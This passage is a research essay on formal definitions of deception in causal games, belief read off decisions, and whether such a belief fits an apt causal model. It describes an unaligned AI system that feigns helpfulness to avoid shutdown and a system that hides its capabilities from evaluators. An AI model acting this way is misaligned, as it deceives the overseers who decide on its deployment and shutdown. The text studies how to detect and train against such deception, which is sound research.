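# Reading a deceived party's beliefs off its decisions in causal models of deception

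## Deception, causal games and the target's belief

On the usual account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. Philosophers have long argued over the details. Computer scientists have taken up the definition more recently, because an AI system that pursues a goal among people or other systems may learn deception as a strategy. Testing a system for deception requires a mathematical definition, and some proposed definitions use causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect in which some of the variables are agents' choices. A causal game has variables for the state of the world and for each agent's actions and gains. It usually has none for agents' beliefs, so some of these definitions infer the deceived party's belief from its decisions. The party that may be deceiving is called the signaller (S), and the party it may be deceiving is called the target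 (T).

### What counts as deceiving

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson loosened the last condition, so that S deceives T when S intentionally causes T to believe something false that S does not believe to be true. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is when it is in fact dangerous, he deceives her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one, which requires him to believe that the bridge is unsafe. Computer scientists have adopted Carson's definition in causal games.

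Unlike "lie", "deceive" is a success verb. A child who falsely tells her mother that she has no homework has lied even if her mother sees through it, but she has deceived her mother only if her mother believes her. Deception also doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. To catch a thief, a householder can pack a bag as though going on holiday. A woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex can answer, truthfully, that the ex has been ill for two weeks, and leave out that she met him the night before. In cases like these, the deception can't be identified from S's words, and whether S deceives T depends entirely on what S intends and what T ends up believing.

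The intention matters because people often mislead each other by accident. Someone who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may leave a listener expecting C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers call this misleading and reserve "deceiving" for deliberate cases. Some add that the false belief must result from evidence S has produced, so planting a belief by brain surgery would not count.

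Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan used a wider definition that includes what they called negative deception, in which S makes T lose a true belief or keeps T from acquiring one. Hiding a page of the newspaper so that someone never learns of an earthquake would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records the objection that this is keeping a person in the dark rather than deceiving them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, differs from thinking that it is Riga. A formal model that uses the wider definition has to represent the absence of a true belief as well as the presence of a false one.

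### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives one variable's value as a function of its direct causes. Modellers usually draw it as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions and determines the truth or probability of counterfactual claims about the system it represents.

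*Causal Reasoning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates the difference between an observation and an intervention. If I see the lights on in a house, I infer that someone is home, but not if I switched them on myself. In the model, an arrow runs from "someone is home" to "the lights are on". Intervening on the lights replaces their equation with a fixed value, which removes that arrow. The intervention can change anything downstream of the lights, but not whether someone is home.

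Counterfactuals combine the two operations. To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken another value, one first updates the probabilities of the background factors using what actually happened, then intervenes on the variable, then computes the result in the altered model. This requires a model in which each variable's causes fully determine its value and all the randomness comes from background factors. The results depend on whether the model represents the situation fairly, and philosophers, including McDonald in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, have asked what makes a model apt in this sense.

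### Causal games

Ordinary causal graphs treat all variables alike, whereas an influence diagram marks some as a single agent's decisions and others as its gains. A multi-agent influence diagram does this for several agents who respond to one another. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) presents these diagrams as the foundation of causal games, which are multi-agent influence diagrams whose arrows all stand for causal relations.

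*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) works through an example from the job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to spend three years at university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated hiring system that receives the worker's education as input but not the worker's temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker and loses 2 if it hires a lazy one. It loses 1 if it turns away a hard worker and nothing if it turns away a lazy one.

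The game has five variables. Temperament is a chance variable, education and the offer are decision variables, and the two payoffs are utility variables. Arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent observes before choosing. One runs from temperament to education, because workers know their own temperament, and another runs from education to the offer. The diagram represents the firm's ignorance only by having no link from temperament to the offer.

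The modeller supplies the equations for chance and utility variables and leaves the decisions open. Policies fill the gap. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing a decision given what it observes, and it may involve randomness. To predict which policies the agents will adopt, modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes: a combination of policies in which no agent can raise its expected utility by changing its own policy alone. The job market has several:

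- Nobody studies, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- Lazy workers stay away from university and hard-working ones go half of the time. The firm hires every graduate and four in five of the rest. The worker can expect 4. (Call this the mixed equilibrium.)
- Everybody studies. The firm hires every graduate and would hire a non-graduate with a probability of at most three in five. The worker can expect 3.5.

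*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses "setting" for one full draw of the chance factors at the start of the game. The setting and the policies together determine every variable. When everybody studies, for instance, the setting "lazy" leads to a degree, an offer, a payoff of 3 for the worker and a loss of 2 for the firm. If a policy makes random choices, the setting also includes the draws that determine them. Hammond and colleagues call a game with this structure a structural causal game, and only a game of this kind supports counterfactuals.

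In the mixed equilibrium, observation, intervention and counterfactual give different expected payoffs for a worker with a degree. If we observe that a worker went to university, the worker must be hard-working, and the expected payoff is 5 − 1 = 4. If someone forces a worker to go, without the firm's knowledge, the worker will be lazy half of the time, so the average cost of studying is 1.5 and the expected payoff is 3.5. If a worker did not go, and we ask how that same worker would have done with a degree, the expected payoff is two thirds of 3 plus one third of 4, or about 3.33, because two thirds of the workers who stay away are lazy.

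Hammond and colleagues distinguish post-policy from pre-policy interventions, a distinction that ordinary causal models do not need. The case of the forced student is a post-policy intervention, in which the firm keeps its old hiring policy because it does not know that anything has changed. Agents learn about a pre-policy intervention before they settle on their policies. For example, if a publicly known lottery sends half of all workers to university, a degree carries no information about temperament, the firm's best policy is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff becomes 4.25. Any definition that compares what an agent did with what it would have done under other information must specify the kind of intervention, since an agent that can revise its policy can behave quite differently from one that cannot.

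### Belief, credence and acceptance

In everyday speech, people either believe a proposition or do not. A person's credence in a proposition is the probability, between 0 and 1, that they give it. A person accepts a proposition when they act as though they knew it to be true, whatever their credence in it.

Suppose a human manager replaces the hiring system in the equilibrium where everybody studies. Lazy and hard-working applicants all have degrees, so a degree is no evidence of diligence, and the manager's credence that a given applicant is hard-working stays at one half. The manager makes the offer anyway, just as they would if they were certain of the applicant's diligence. The manager therefore accepts that the applicant is hard-working while only half believing it.

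Suppose the manager's credence that the applicant is hard-working is c. With these payoffs, an offer has an expected value of 3c − 2(1 − c) = 5c − 2, and a refusal has an expected value of −c, so an offer is better whenever c is above one third. A manager with a credence of 0.4 therefore hires the applicant despite thinking the applicant is probably lazy. Nobody would ordinarily say that this manager believes the applicant is hard-working, yet a manager who knew that the applicant was hard-working would make the same decision.

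A person can even accept a claim without believing it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker imagined two guests at a party who talk about "the man drinking a martini", although both know, and each knows that the other knows, that the drink is not a martini. They accept the description during the conversation because it conveniently identifies the man. Neither would have to act on it when fetching him another drink. So a person can accept a claim for one purpose and not for the next, while beliefs do not normally change with the purpose.

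Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, equate belief with acceptance, which they argue is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This has some merit, since a lazy graduate who wants the job gets it once the manager makes the offer, whatever the manager's private doubts. But deception is usually defined in terms of false belief, and a manager who knowingly takes a good bet at even odds has not obviously been fooled. In that example, the degree also left the manager's credence unchanged.

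### The missing variable

Whether a lazy graduate hired by the automated system has deceived the firm depends on what the firm, or its hiring system, believed. The worker studied for three years in order to get the offer, so the intent is there, and the worker knows that the proposition "this worker is hard-working" is false. The usual definition of deception also mentions the target's belief in the proposition, but none of the game's five variables records it. The game contains only decisions and facts that an observer could in principle check, which leaves open how the target's belief enters the analysis.

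The employer's belief is implicit in the model only if we assume that the employer has the right numbers. The calculations above made this assumption when they used the proportion of lazy workers and the workers' policy to compute the credence that a well-informed employer should have after seeing a degree. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that all agents in multi-agent influence diagrams share correct prior beliefs about the world and about one another, so the diagrams "do not explicitly model the agents' subjective or higher-order beliefs". (Higher-order beliefs are beliefs about other agents' beliefs.) Such an employer can be wrong about a particular applicant but not about applicants on average, whereas real targets of deception are often wrong in both ways.

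Foxabbott and colleagues give the example of an AI system under evaluation that wants to be deployed. The system thinks the human evaluator sees only its report of its capabilities and will deploy it if they look low. In fact, the evaluator also sees the capabilities and is testing for honesty. A highly capable system would therefore hide its abilities and fail to be deployed. A single ordinary diagram cannot represent this, because the system is mistaken about which game it is in, so they extend the formalism to give each agent its own model of the game.

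Ward and colleagues instead leave the belief out of the graph. This is partly for a practical reason. Researchers can log what an agent observes and does but not what it believes, and a variable for belief would need an equation that somebody has to guess. Leaving it out also avoids a philosophical dispute. The traditional definition of deception applies to anything capable of having beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants. It is debatable whether this includes a program that makes job offers based on workers' education, but researchers can find out what the program would do with a different input by running it. Ward and colleagues therefore define belief and intention by behaviour alone, and describe this as "side-stepping the contentious ascription of theory of mind to AI systems".

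A behavioural definition also makes it possible to check for deception automatically, without psychological data. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a procedure that takes a game, the agents' policies and a proposition, goes through every possible setting, and reports whether S deceives T in any of them. They tried it on two small games and concede that checking every setting may become intractable in larger ones.

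In their definition, Ward and colleagues identify the target's belief by comparing what the target does with what it would have done had it known the truth. They acknowledge that beliefs may not be identifiable from behaviour, and that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one would.

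## How the definition reads a belief off a decision

The behavioural definition of belief developed from an attempt to define deception without mentioning belief. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines when one agent has an incentive to deceive another, using only the agents' decisions and payoffs. A year later, the same researchers added behavioural definitions of belief and intention. In each version, the modeller adds an information link so that the target observes the fact in question, then checks whether the target's decision changes.

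### Incentives to signal and to deceive

The main example in the 2022 paper is a shutdown game. An AI system, S, is either aligned with human preferences or unaligned, with equal probability. S knows which, but the human, T, does not. S chooses whether to help humans, and T sees this choice before deciding whether to shut S down. An aligned S gains 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned S. Both types also gain 10 if T leaves them running and lose 10 if T shuts them down. T gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and loses 1 otherwise.

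In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse, both types help, and T shuts down only systems that don't. An unaligned S gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping, but would get 1 − 10 = −9 by acting on its own preferences. T therefore never shuts anything down and is wrong half the time.

The definition of an incentive to deceive builds on two others:

- **Influence.** S has an incentive to influence T's decision if S could have played some worse policy to which every best response by T would have led to different decisions. In the shutdown game, the worse policy is to help only when aligned. T would then shut down half of all systems.
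- **Signalling.** S has an incentive to signal its type if it has an incentive to influence T's decision but would have none in a modified game where T observes the type directly. With the extra link, T shuts down exactly the unaligned systems whatever S does, so S has no influence left.
- **Deception.** S has an incentive to deceive T about its type if it has an incentive to signal it, and T decides differently at the equilibrium from how it would decide after observing the type. At the equilibrium T spares every system, but with the extra link it would spare only half.

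S's behaviour might affect T's decision in several ways at once, and the modified game isolates one of them. If all of the influence vanishes when T can see S's type, it must have depended on what T did not know about that type. Ward and colleagues note that when S's action serves another purpose besides influencing T's beliefs, it is unclear how to separate the two without modelling beliefs explicitly.

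They also call a policy truthful if it always leads T to act as though T had observed the fact. In a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal something, they prove that S has an incentive to deceive T about it if and only if S's policy is not truthful. They also prove that T does best when S is truthful in games where S's decision affects T's payoff only through T's own decision. In the shutdown game, T would earn 1 every time with a truthful S, but earns 0 on average at the equilibrium.

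This definition is very broad. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault, and its designers reward it for giving the location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human learns nothing and has to guess. By the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about the diamond, although it gains nothing from a wrong guess. In a third example, an AI system in a nuclear command centre can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. Its goal is to avoid a launch, while the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. If an attack is less likely than not, the system withholds the report and the human does not launch. By the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about the report's contents, even though it does not know them.

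Ward and colleagues describe this generality as both a strength and a weakness. A system with no such incentive offers a high level of assurance, since the definition covers falsehoods, omissions and denying access to information. But many philosophers think that deception must be intentional, and one could describe the vault's operator as merely ignorant. The definition also identifies what S has an incentive to deceive T about, but not any false belief T holds about it.

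### Belief, intention and deception

In their 2023 paper, Ward and colleagues supply the missing content. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knows that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ was false. To apply this to T, one needs three decisions:

- d, the decision T actually makes
- d₁, the decision T would make if it knew φ to be true
- d₀, the decision T would make if it knew φ to be false

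T believes φ when d = d₁ and d ≠ d₀. If φ is in fact false, T has a false belief.

The requirement that d ≠ d₀ is the responsiveness condition. Without it, the definition would count T as believing every proposition that has no bearing on its choice. For example, a general who would hold back in any weather acts as he would if he knew it was raining, and also as he would if he knew it was dry, so he would count as believing both. With the condition, he has no behavioural belief about the weather.

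Working out d₁ and d₀ requires a new policy for T, because T's existing policy has no instructions for the new observation. In the 2022 definition, T adopts a best response given the extra information while the other agents' policies stay fixed. When φ is false, T can't know that φ is true, so d₁ must be the decision that T's new policy would produce if it received "φ is true" as an input, with the rest of the world unchanged.

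Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance, which means acting as though one knew φ to be true. They add the responsiveness condition so that an observer can infer the belief from behaviour.

Ward and colleagues define intention in a similar way. S intends to influence a variable if influencing it was the reason for S's decision, so that S would have decided differently if the effect had already been guaranteed. This distinguishes aims from side effects. The system guarding the diamond would make the same unintelligible prediction regardless of what the operator was going to guess, so it does not intend to influence the guess. They add that an agent intends to bring about the best possible outcome of a variable it influences.

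With these two notions, S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The intention is about T's decision, whereas in the usual account of deception it is about T's belief. The decision can stand in for the belief because belief is defined in terms of decisions.

Ward and colleagues use two examples to show that the definition excludes honest mistakes. In the first, a submarine truthfully signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise corrupts the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine intended to influence the second's course, but not to send it the wrong way, so there is no deception. In the other example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player forms a false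 belief, but this is not deception because the umpire believes the call too.

### The war game

Their main example is a war game. Like the shutdown game, it derives from a signalling game by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S observes which. S decides whether to defend or retreat. T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gains 1 if it attacks a weak S or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. S gains 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for taking the action that its type prefers, which is defending for a strong S and retreating for a weak one. The payoffs are therefore:

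| S's type | S's decision | T's decision | S's payoff | T's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Defend | Attack | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Retreat | No attack | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | Attack | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | Retreat | No attack | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 |

Ward and colleagues consider the policies under which S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. These form a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by switching. If S retreated, T would attack, so a strong S would get 0 instead of 3 and a weak S would get 1 instead of 2. T sees S defend every time, so its expected payoff is 0.9 if it holds back and 0.1 if it attacks. T's readiness to attack a retreating S does not lower T's payoff, because S never retreats, but it stops a weak S from retreating.

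(The game has another equilibrium, in which both types retreat and T attacks only if S defends. The honest policy, under which S defends when strong and retreats when weak, is not part of any equilibrium. T's best response would be to attack whenever S retreated, and a weak S would then do better by defending.)

Now let φ be "S is strong". At the equilibrium in which S always defends, T does not attack, whatever S's type. If T knew that S was strong, it would not attack, and if it knew that S was weak, it would attack, because in each case that choice gives it a payoff of 1 rather than 0. These choices don't depend on S's policy, because T's payoff depends only on S's type and T's own decision. T's actual decision therefore matches the one it would make if it knew φ to be true and differs from the one it would make if it knew φ to be false. By the definition, in every setting T believes that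 S is strong, and this belief is false when S is weak.

To deceive T, S must also intend to bring about T's decision. If T were certain not to attack, S would get 3 from the honest policy whatever its type, but 2.9 on average from always defending. It would switch to the honest policy, so preventing an attack must have been its reason for always defending. Finally, S must not believe that it is strong. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so its decision does not respond to φ and the responsiveness condition fails. When S is weak, all three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

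### What happens to the two agents' beliefs

T's credence that S is strong is 0.9 at the start of the game. After T sees S defend, Bayes' rule gives

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9,

so S's action has not changed T's credence at all. If T could not see S's decision, it would hold back anyway and would have the same behavioural belief. What S's policy does is deprive T of information. Under the honest policy, T's credence would rise to 1 whenever S defended and fall to 0 whenever S retreated, and T would earn 1 every time instead of 0.9 on average.

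Whether S has caused T's false belief therefore depends on what we compare S with. S has caused it compared with an honest S, which would have retreated when weak, so that T would have attacked, but not compared with an S that T can't observe. Ward and colleagues say their second condition captures that T is caused to have a false belief, but the condition as stated requires only that T has one.

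Many philosophers would hesitate to call this deception. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis hold that a signal misleads a receiver only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate, and that a signal is "simply uninformative" if the sender uses it in every state of the world. By that standard, a weak S keeps T uninformed without deceiving it. Chisholm and Feehan take a wider view of deception that includes keeping someone from acquiring a true belief, and on that view S does deceive T.

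The behavioural test gives a stranger result for S's beliefs about its own strength. S observes its type before it decides, so in the ordinary sense it knows whether it is strong. But it defends either way, so by the test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. Under the honest policy, S would observe the same thing, but its decision would depend on its type, so it would count as having a true belief about its type.

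This still gives the right answer in the war game, because the definition requires only that S does not believe φ. Sahbane and colleagues write that S does not believe it is weak, when the condition is that S does not believe it is strong, but the slip does not change the result because S believes neither. The result does depend on using Carson's definition rather than the traditional one. Under the traditional definition and the behavioural test of belief, a weak S that always defends would not count as deceiving, because it does not believe the proposition to be false.

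The war game illustrates both of the limits that Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs, and here S knows its own type but its decision does not show it. Belief is also all or nothing. At these payoffs T holds back whenever its credence that S is strong is above one half, so the definition attributes the same belief to a T that is 51% sure and a T that is certain. (Changing the stakes would move this threshold.)

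T also cannot suspend judgement. It has only two options and would choose differently depending on S's type, so it always acts either as though it knew S was strong or as though it knew S was weak.

### Checking for deception automatically

Besides the game, the agents' policies and the proposition φ, the checking procedure of Sahbane and colleagues takes a reference policy for S as an input. It needs one to test intention, because the question whether S would have acted otherwise requires an alternative. For each setting, the algorithm:

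1. runs the game with the given policies;
2. computes whether S intends to cause T's decision, relative to the reference policy;
3. computes whether S and T each believe φ;
4. checks whether φ is true;
5. reports deception if S intends to cause the decision, T believes φ, S does not, and φ is false.

The algorithm stops as soon as it finds a setting in which S deceives T. If it checks every setting and finds none, it reports that the policy is not deceptive. Its result is therefore correct, provided that one accepts the definition. It checks only one proposition per run, so a user who wants to rule out deception about several propositions must run it for each.

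The researchers used this check to train agents that do not deceive. In their method, called shielding, S starts with a reference policy that the researchers know to be safe. During training, the program computes a better policy for S and checks it for deception. If the policy passes, it becomes S's new policy and the new reference. Otherwise, S keeps the old one.

They compared shielding with path-specific objectives, an existing method that removes the link from S's decision to T's decision during training. S then can't influence T, so it has no reason to deceive T. But S also can't learn to inform or persuade T.

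The researchers tried both methods on two games. In the war game, when they applied neither method, S learned the deceptive policy of always defending. With either method, it learned the honest policy. Removing the link works here because S still gets 1 for the action its type prefers, which is enough to teach a weak S to retreat and a strong S to defend.

In the second game, a number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a switch Y is on with probability 0.1. S observes both and reports a number to T, who then bets on X. S gains when T bets correctly, but when Y is on, S gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). S can report X every time, or it can report X when Y is off and the next number up when Y is on. In either case, T does best to bet on the reported number, because even a deceptive S tells the truth nine times in ten.

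With shielding, S learned the best honest policy, which is always to report X. With path-specific objectives, it learned nothing, because S can gain in this game only by influencing T.

Suppose that X is 0, Y is on, and a deceptive S reports 1. T bets on 1. It would have made the same bet if it had known that X was 1, and a different bet if it had known that X was not 1, so by the behavioural test T falsely believes that X is 1. The report changes T's credences from one third for each number to 0.9 for 1, 0.1 for 0 and zero for 2. T's credence in the truth has fallen, so the report is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. The algorithm classifies S's policy as deceptive in both games, although S makes T's credences less accurate in only one of them.

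Sahbane and colleagues present these experiments as a proof of concept. Each game has a single round, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. For larger problems, they suggest sampling the settings instead of checking them all, which would give up the guarantee of finding every deception. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and they do not know whether it reliably reaches a good policy. T is simulated and follows a fixed policy throughout, so there was no independent measure of its beliefs to compare with those the algorithm attributed to it.

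### Deceptive signals in biology

Biologists defined deception by the deceived party's response well before computer scientists did, and for a similar reason, since animals' intentions and beliefs are difficult to measure. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) starts from a definition that Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers something Y from a signaller and responds in a way that is appropriate if Y means X, but X is not the case. For example, an animal hears an alarm call and flees, although there is no predator.

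The definition depends on what Y means to the receiver. Biologists infer that Y means X from two observations: signallers usually produce Y when X is true, and the receiver responds to Y in a way that would be beneficial if X were true. An alarm call means "predator" because animals mostly give it when a predator is near and those that hear it run away.

Mitchell noted that his definition does not distinguish deception from error. Under it, an animal that mistakes a shadow for a hawk and gives an alarm call would be deceiving its neighbours. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add that the receiver's response must benefit the signaller, meaning that it increases the share of the signaller's genes in later generations. This requirement partly replaces the requirement of intention in the traditional definition. Biologists call this functional deception, to distinguish it from intentional deception,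 in which the signaller intends the receiver to form a false belief.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applied this definition to AI systems that communicate with people, and partly inspired the 2022 definitions of incentives. Kenton and colleagues thought the benefit to the signaller would be easier to establish for an AI system than for an animal, since the system's designers choose and measure the objective it pursues. They also counted withholding a signal as deception, because people want AI systems to cooperate with them. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withheld signals because nobody expects animals to cooperate in most of the situations that biologists study, such as fights and courtship.

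A response that is appropriate if Y means X has the same role in Mitchell's definition as acting as though one knew φ has in the causal definition. But Searcy and Nowicki infer meaning from a correlation over many signals, whereas Ward and colleagues compare decisions in a game and its modified versions. The two approaches can disagree about the war game. S always defends, so defending is not correlated with strength, and it is hard to see how it could mean "strong" to T. In *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), Searcy and Nowicki expect signals at an evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable enough that a receiver is better off responding to them than ignoring them. S's reports in the guessing game are this reliable, since T wins nine times in ten by following them and would win one time in three by guessing. In the war game, T gets 0.9 whether or not it responds to S.

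This field has no settled definition either. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) argues that no earlier definition is fully adequate, and proposes one that takes into account the population in which the animals interact. One difficult case is the female *Photuris* firefly, which imitates the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males who respond. The male's response benefits her and would be appropriate if she were a mate, so by Searcy and Nowicki's definition she deceives him. Fallis and Lewis disagree, at least once the practice has reached equilibrium. The male can then learn from the signal only that a female of one kind or the other is nearby. The signal raises the probability of both without changing the ratio between them, so his probabilities become more accurate. Fallis and Lewis admit that they have to accept this counterintuitive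 conclusion, and describe the female as sneaky but not deceptive.

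## Whether such a belief can be a variable in an apt causal model

Ward and colleagues define T's belief by comparing decisions and don't include it in the graph. But to say that a message made T believe something, and that T then acted on the belief, is to describe a causal chain with the belief in the middle. The obvious way to represent this chain is to give the belief its own variable. Whether a belief defined by comparing decisions can be such a variable depends on what makes a causal model apt, meaning good enough to draw causal conclusions from.

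### Criteria for apt models

Philosophers proposed most of the criteria for an apt model while trying to define actual causation, the relation between a particular event and the events that brought it about. On the simplest definition, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The model determines what would have happened, so a bad model gives wrong verdicts about what caused what. According to McDonald, who surveyed this literature, philosophers dispute almost all of the criteria, but everyone accepts that an apt model must be accurate, that the values of each variable must exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and that different variables must stand for distinct things.

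An accurate model gets the starting conditions right and implies only true counterfactuals. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* gives the example of a hiker who drops a lit match on dry kindling and starts a fire. The fire needed both the flame and the dry wood. An equation that makes either one sufficient also predicts the actual fire, but it wrongly implies that an unlit match dropped on the dry kindling would have started one.

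*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2011) gives an example of a variable whose values do not exclude one another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. Suppose a single variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The model then can't represent both rocks hitting or both missing, and Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition.

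Some philosophers add that a variable's values should represent only serious possibilities. If the Queen had watered a stranger's plants, they would not have died, so a model with a variable for her watering them implies that her failure to do so was a cause of their death. Leaving out this remote possibility avoids the problem. The requirement is controversial because someone has to decide which possibilities are serious, and if that is up to us, then what caused what is partly up to us too.

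Distinctness requires that variables not be logically related. Halpern and Hitchcock use David Lewis's example in which Martha says "hello" loudly. She could not have said it loudly without saying it, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. If a model has a variable for each, a modeller can make the meaningless intervention of setting "Martha says hello" to no and "Martha says hello loudly" to yes.

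James Woodward and others state a related requirement called independent fixability, under which it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. McDonald notes that this seems to follow from distinctness if "possible" means the same thing in both. But what is possible depends on what we hold fixed. In one of her examples, two lamps share a switch, and a single piece of copper wire closes one circuit or the other. With only one wire, the lamps can't both be on, so they should share a variable. If we allow for a second wire, they can both be on, and each lamp needs its own variable. McDonald concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities, which she calls a modal profile.

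An apt model's verdicts should also stay the same when the modeller adds variables. In a model with variables only for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the bottle, the two throws play identical roles, so both count as causes. Once the modeller adds variables for whether each rock hits, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a model is good enough once further variables stop changing the verdict.

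Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding variables to a model can make its verdict alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. He also shows that, under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, a new variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but later variables can't turn it back. McDonald reports that few philosophers treat stable verdicts as a separate criterion, and that most expect stability to follow from some other condition.

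Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, among others, require variables to describe intrinsic features of things. This rules out a variable for whether McDonald, a living philosopher, is "such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 B.C." In a model with that variable, a fact about McDonald would count as a cause of Plato's grief. McDonald agrees that this is absurd but thinks the requirement is too strong, because it also excludes Socrates' wife Xanthippe becoming a widow, which might have saddened her even if she had little love for Socrates. McDonald suggests excluding only purely extrinsic features.

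The remaining criterion concerns what a model leaves out. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a king's coffee. A bodyguard has already put an antidote in it, as he does every morning, and the king survives. In a model with three variables, the king survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. The equation has the same form as one for two rocks that hit a window at the same time, each hard enough to break it alone. Intuitively, both throws caused the window to break, but the antidote didn't cause the king to survive. A definition that uses only the equations can't distinguish the two cases.

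Halpern and Hitchcock solve this by ranking situations by how normal they are. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so their definition ignores what the antidote would have done if there had been poison. Blanchard and Schaffer instead require a model to include the situation's essential structure, an idea from Hitchcock. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, finds "essential" too vague and proposes a more precise replacement, evident mediation. A variable fully mediates between two others if all of one's influence on the other passes through it, and partially mediates if some of that influence bypasses it. Under this proposal, modellers must include partial mediators but may leave out full ones. In the king's case, the missing partial mediator is whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Once the model includes it, the antidote no longer counts as a cause of the king's survival.

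### Belief as a yes/no variable

Let B be 1 when T has the behavioural belief that φ, and 0 when it does not. In the war game, where φ is "S is strong", T would hold back if it knew that S was strong and attack if it knew that S was weak. B is therefore 1 exactly when T does not attack:

| | T holds back | T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | Possible | Impossible |
| B = 0 | Impossible | Possible |

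The same link between B and T's decision exists in every game. If T would make one decision knowing φ to be true and another knowing it to be false, then B is 1 when T makes the first decision and 0 otherwise. If T would decide the same way in both cases, B is 0 whatever T does. So once we know what T would decide in each case, its actual decision determines B.

When T has more than two options, B is a coarser description of the decision. In the guessing game, let φ be "X is 1". B is 1 if T bets on 1 and 0 if T bets on 0 or 2, so only three of the six combinations of bet and B are possible. The bet is related to B much as saying "hello" loudly is related to saying "hello".

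B also gives the same value to states of mind that most people would want to distinguish. For the proposition "it is raining", B is 0 for a general who holds back because he is convinced that it is dry. B is also 0 for a general who would hold back whatever he believed about the weather. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a similar problem with soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer when orders conflict. If the variable for each officer's order has only the values "march" and "no order", the model can't represent a conflict, so they add a third value for any other order. A modeller could likewise give B a third value for an unresponsive T, but T's decision, together with what T would have decided with more information, would still determine B's value.

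McDonald's point about background possibilities suggests a defence. The two empty combinations in the war game are impossible only if we hold T's payoffs fixed. If T preferred to fight strong opponents and spare weak ones, it would attack when it knew that S was strong and hold back when it knew that S was weak, so it could attack when B is 1. If we allow for such preferences, all four combinations are possible, just as both lamps can be on if we allow for more wire.

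The defence works in theory, but it changes what an intervention on B would be. To move from "T holds back and B is 1" to "T attacks and B is 1", someone would have to change what T wants without changing its opinion of S. If the model had a variable for T's preferences, those preferences and T's decision would together determine B, so B would again be logically tied to the decision.

### Three places for the variable

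Suppose a modeller adds B to the war game anyway, holding the payoffs fixed. One option is to make B an effect of T's decision. If someone forces T to attack, B changes from 1 to 0, as the definition requires. But if the modeller sets B to 0 directly, T still holds back, because intervening on an effect does not change its cause. The definition excludes T holding back with B at 0. The order of events is also strange, because S's signal would produce the belief only by first producing the decision, and the belief could not explain anything about that decision.

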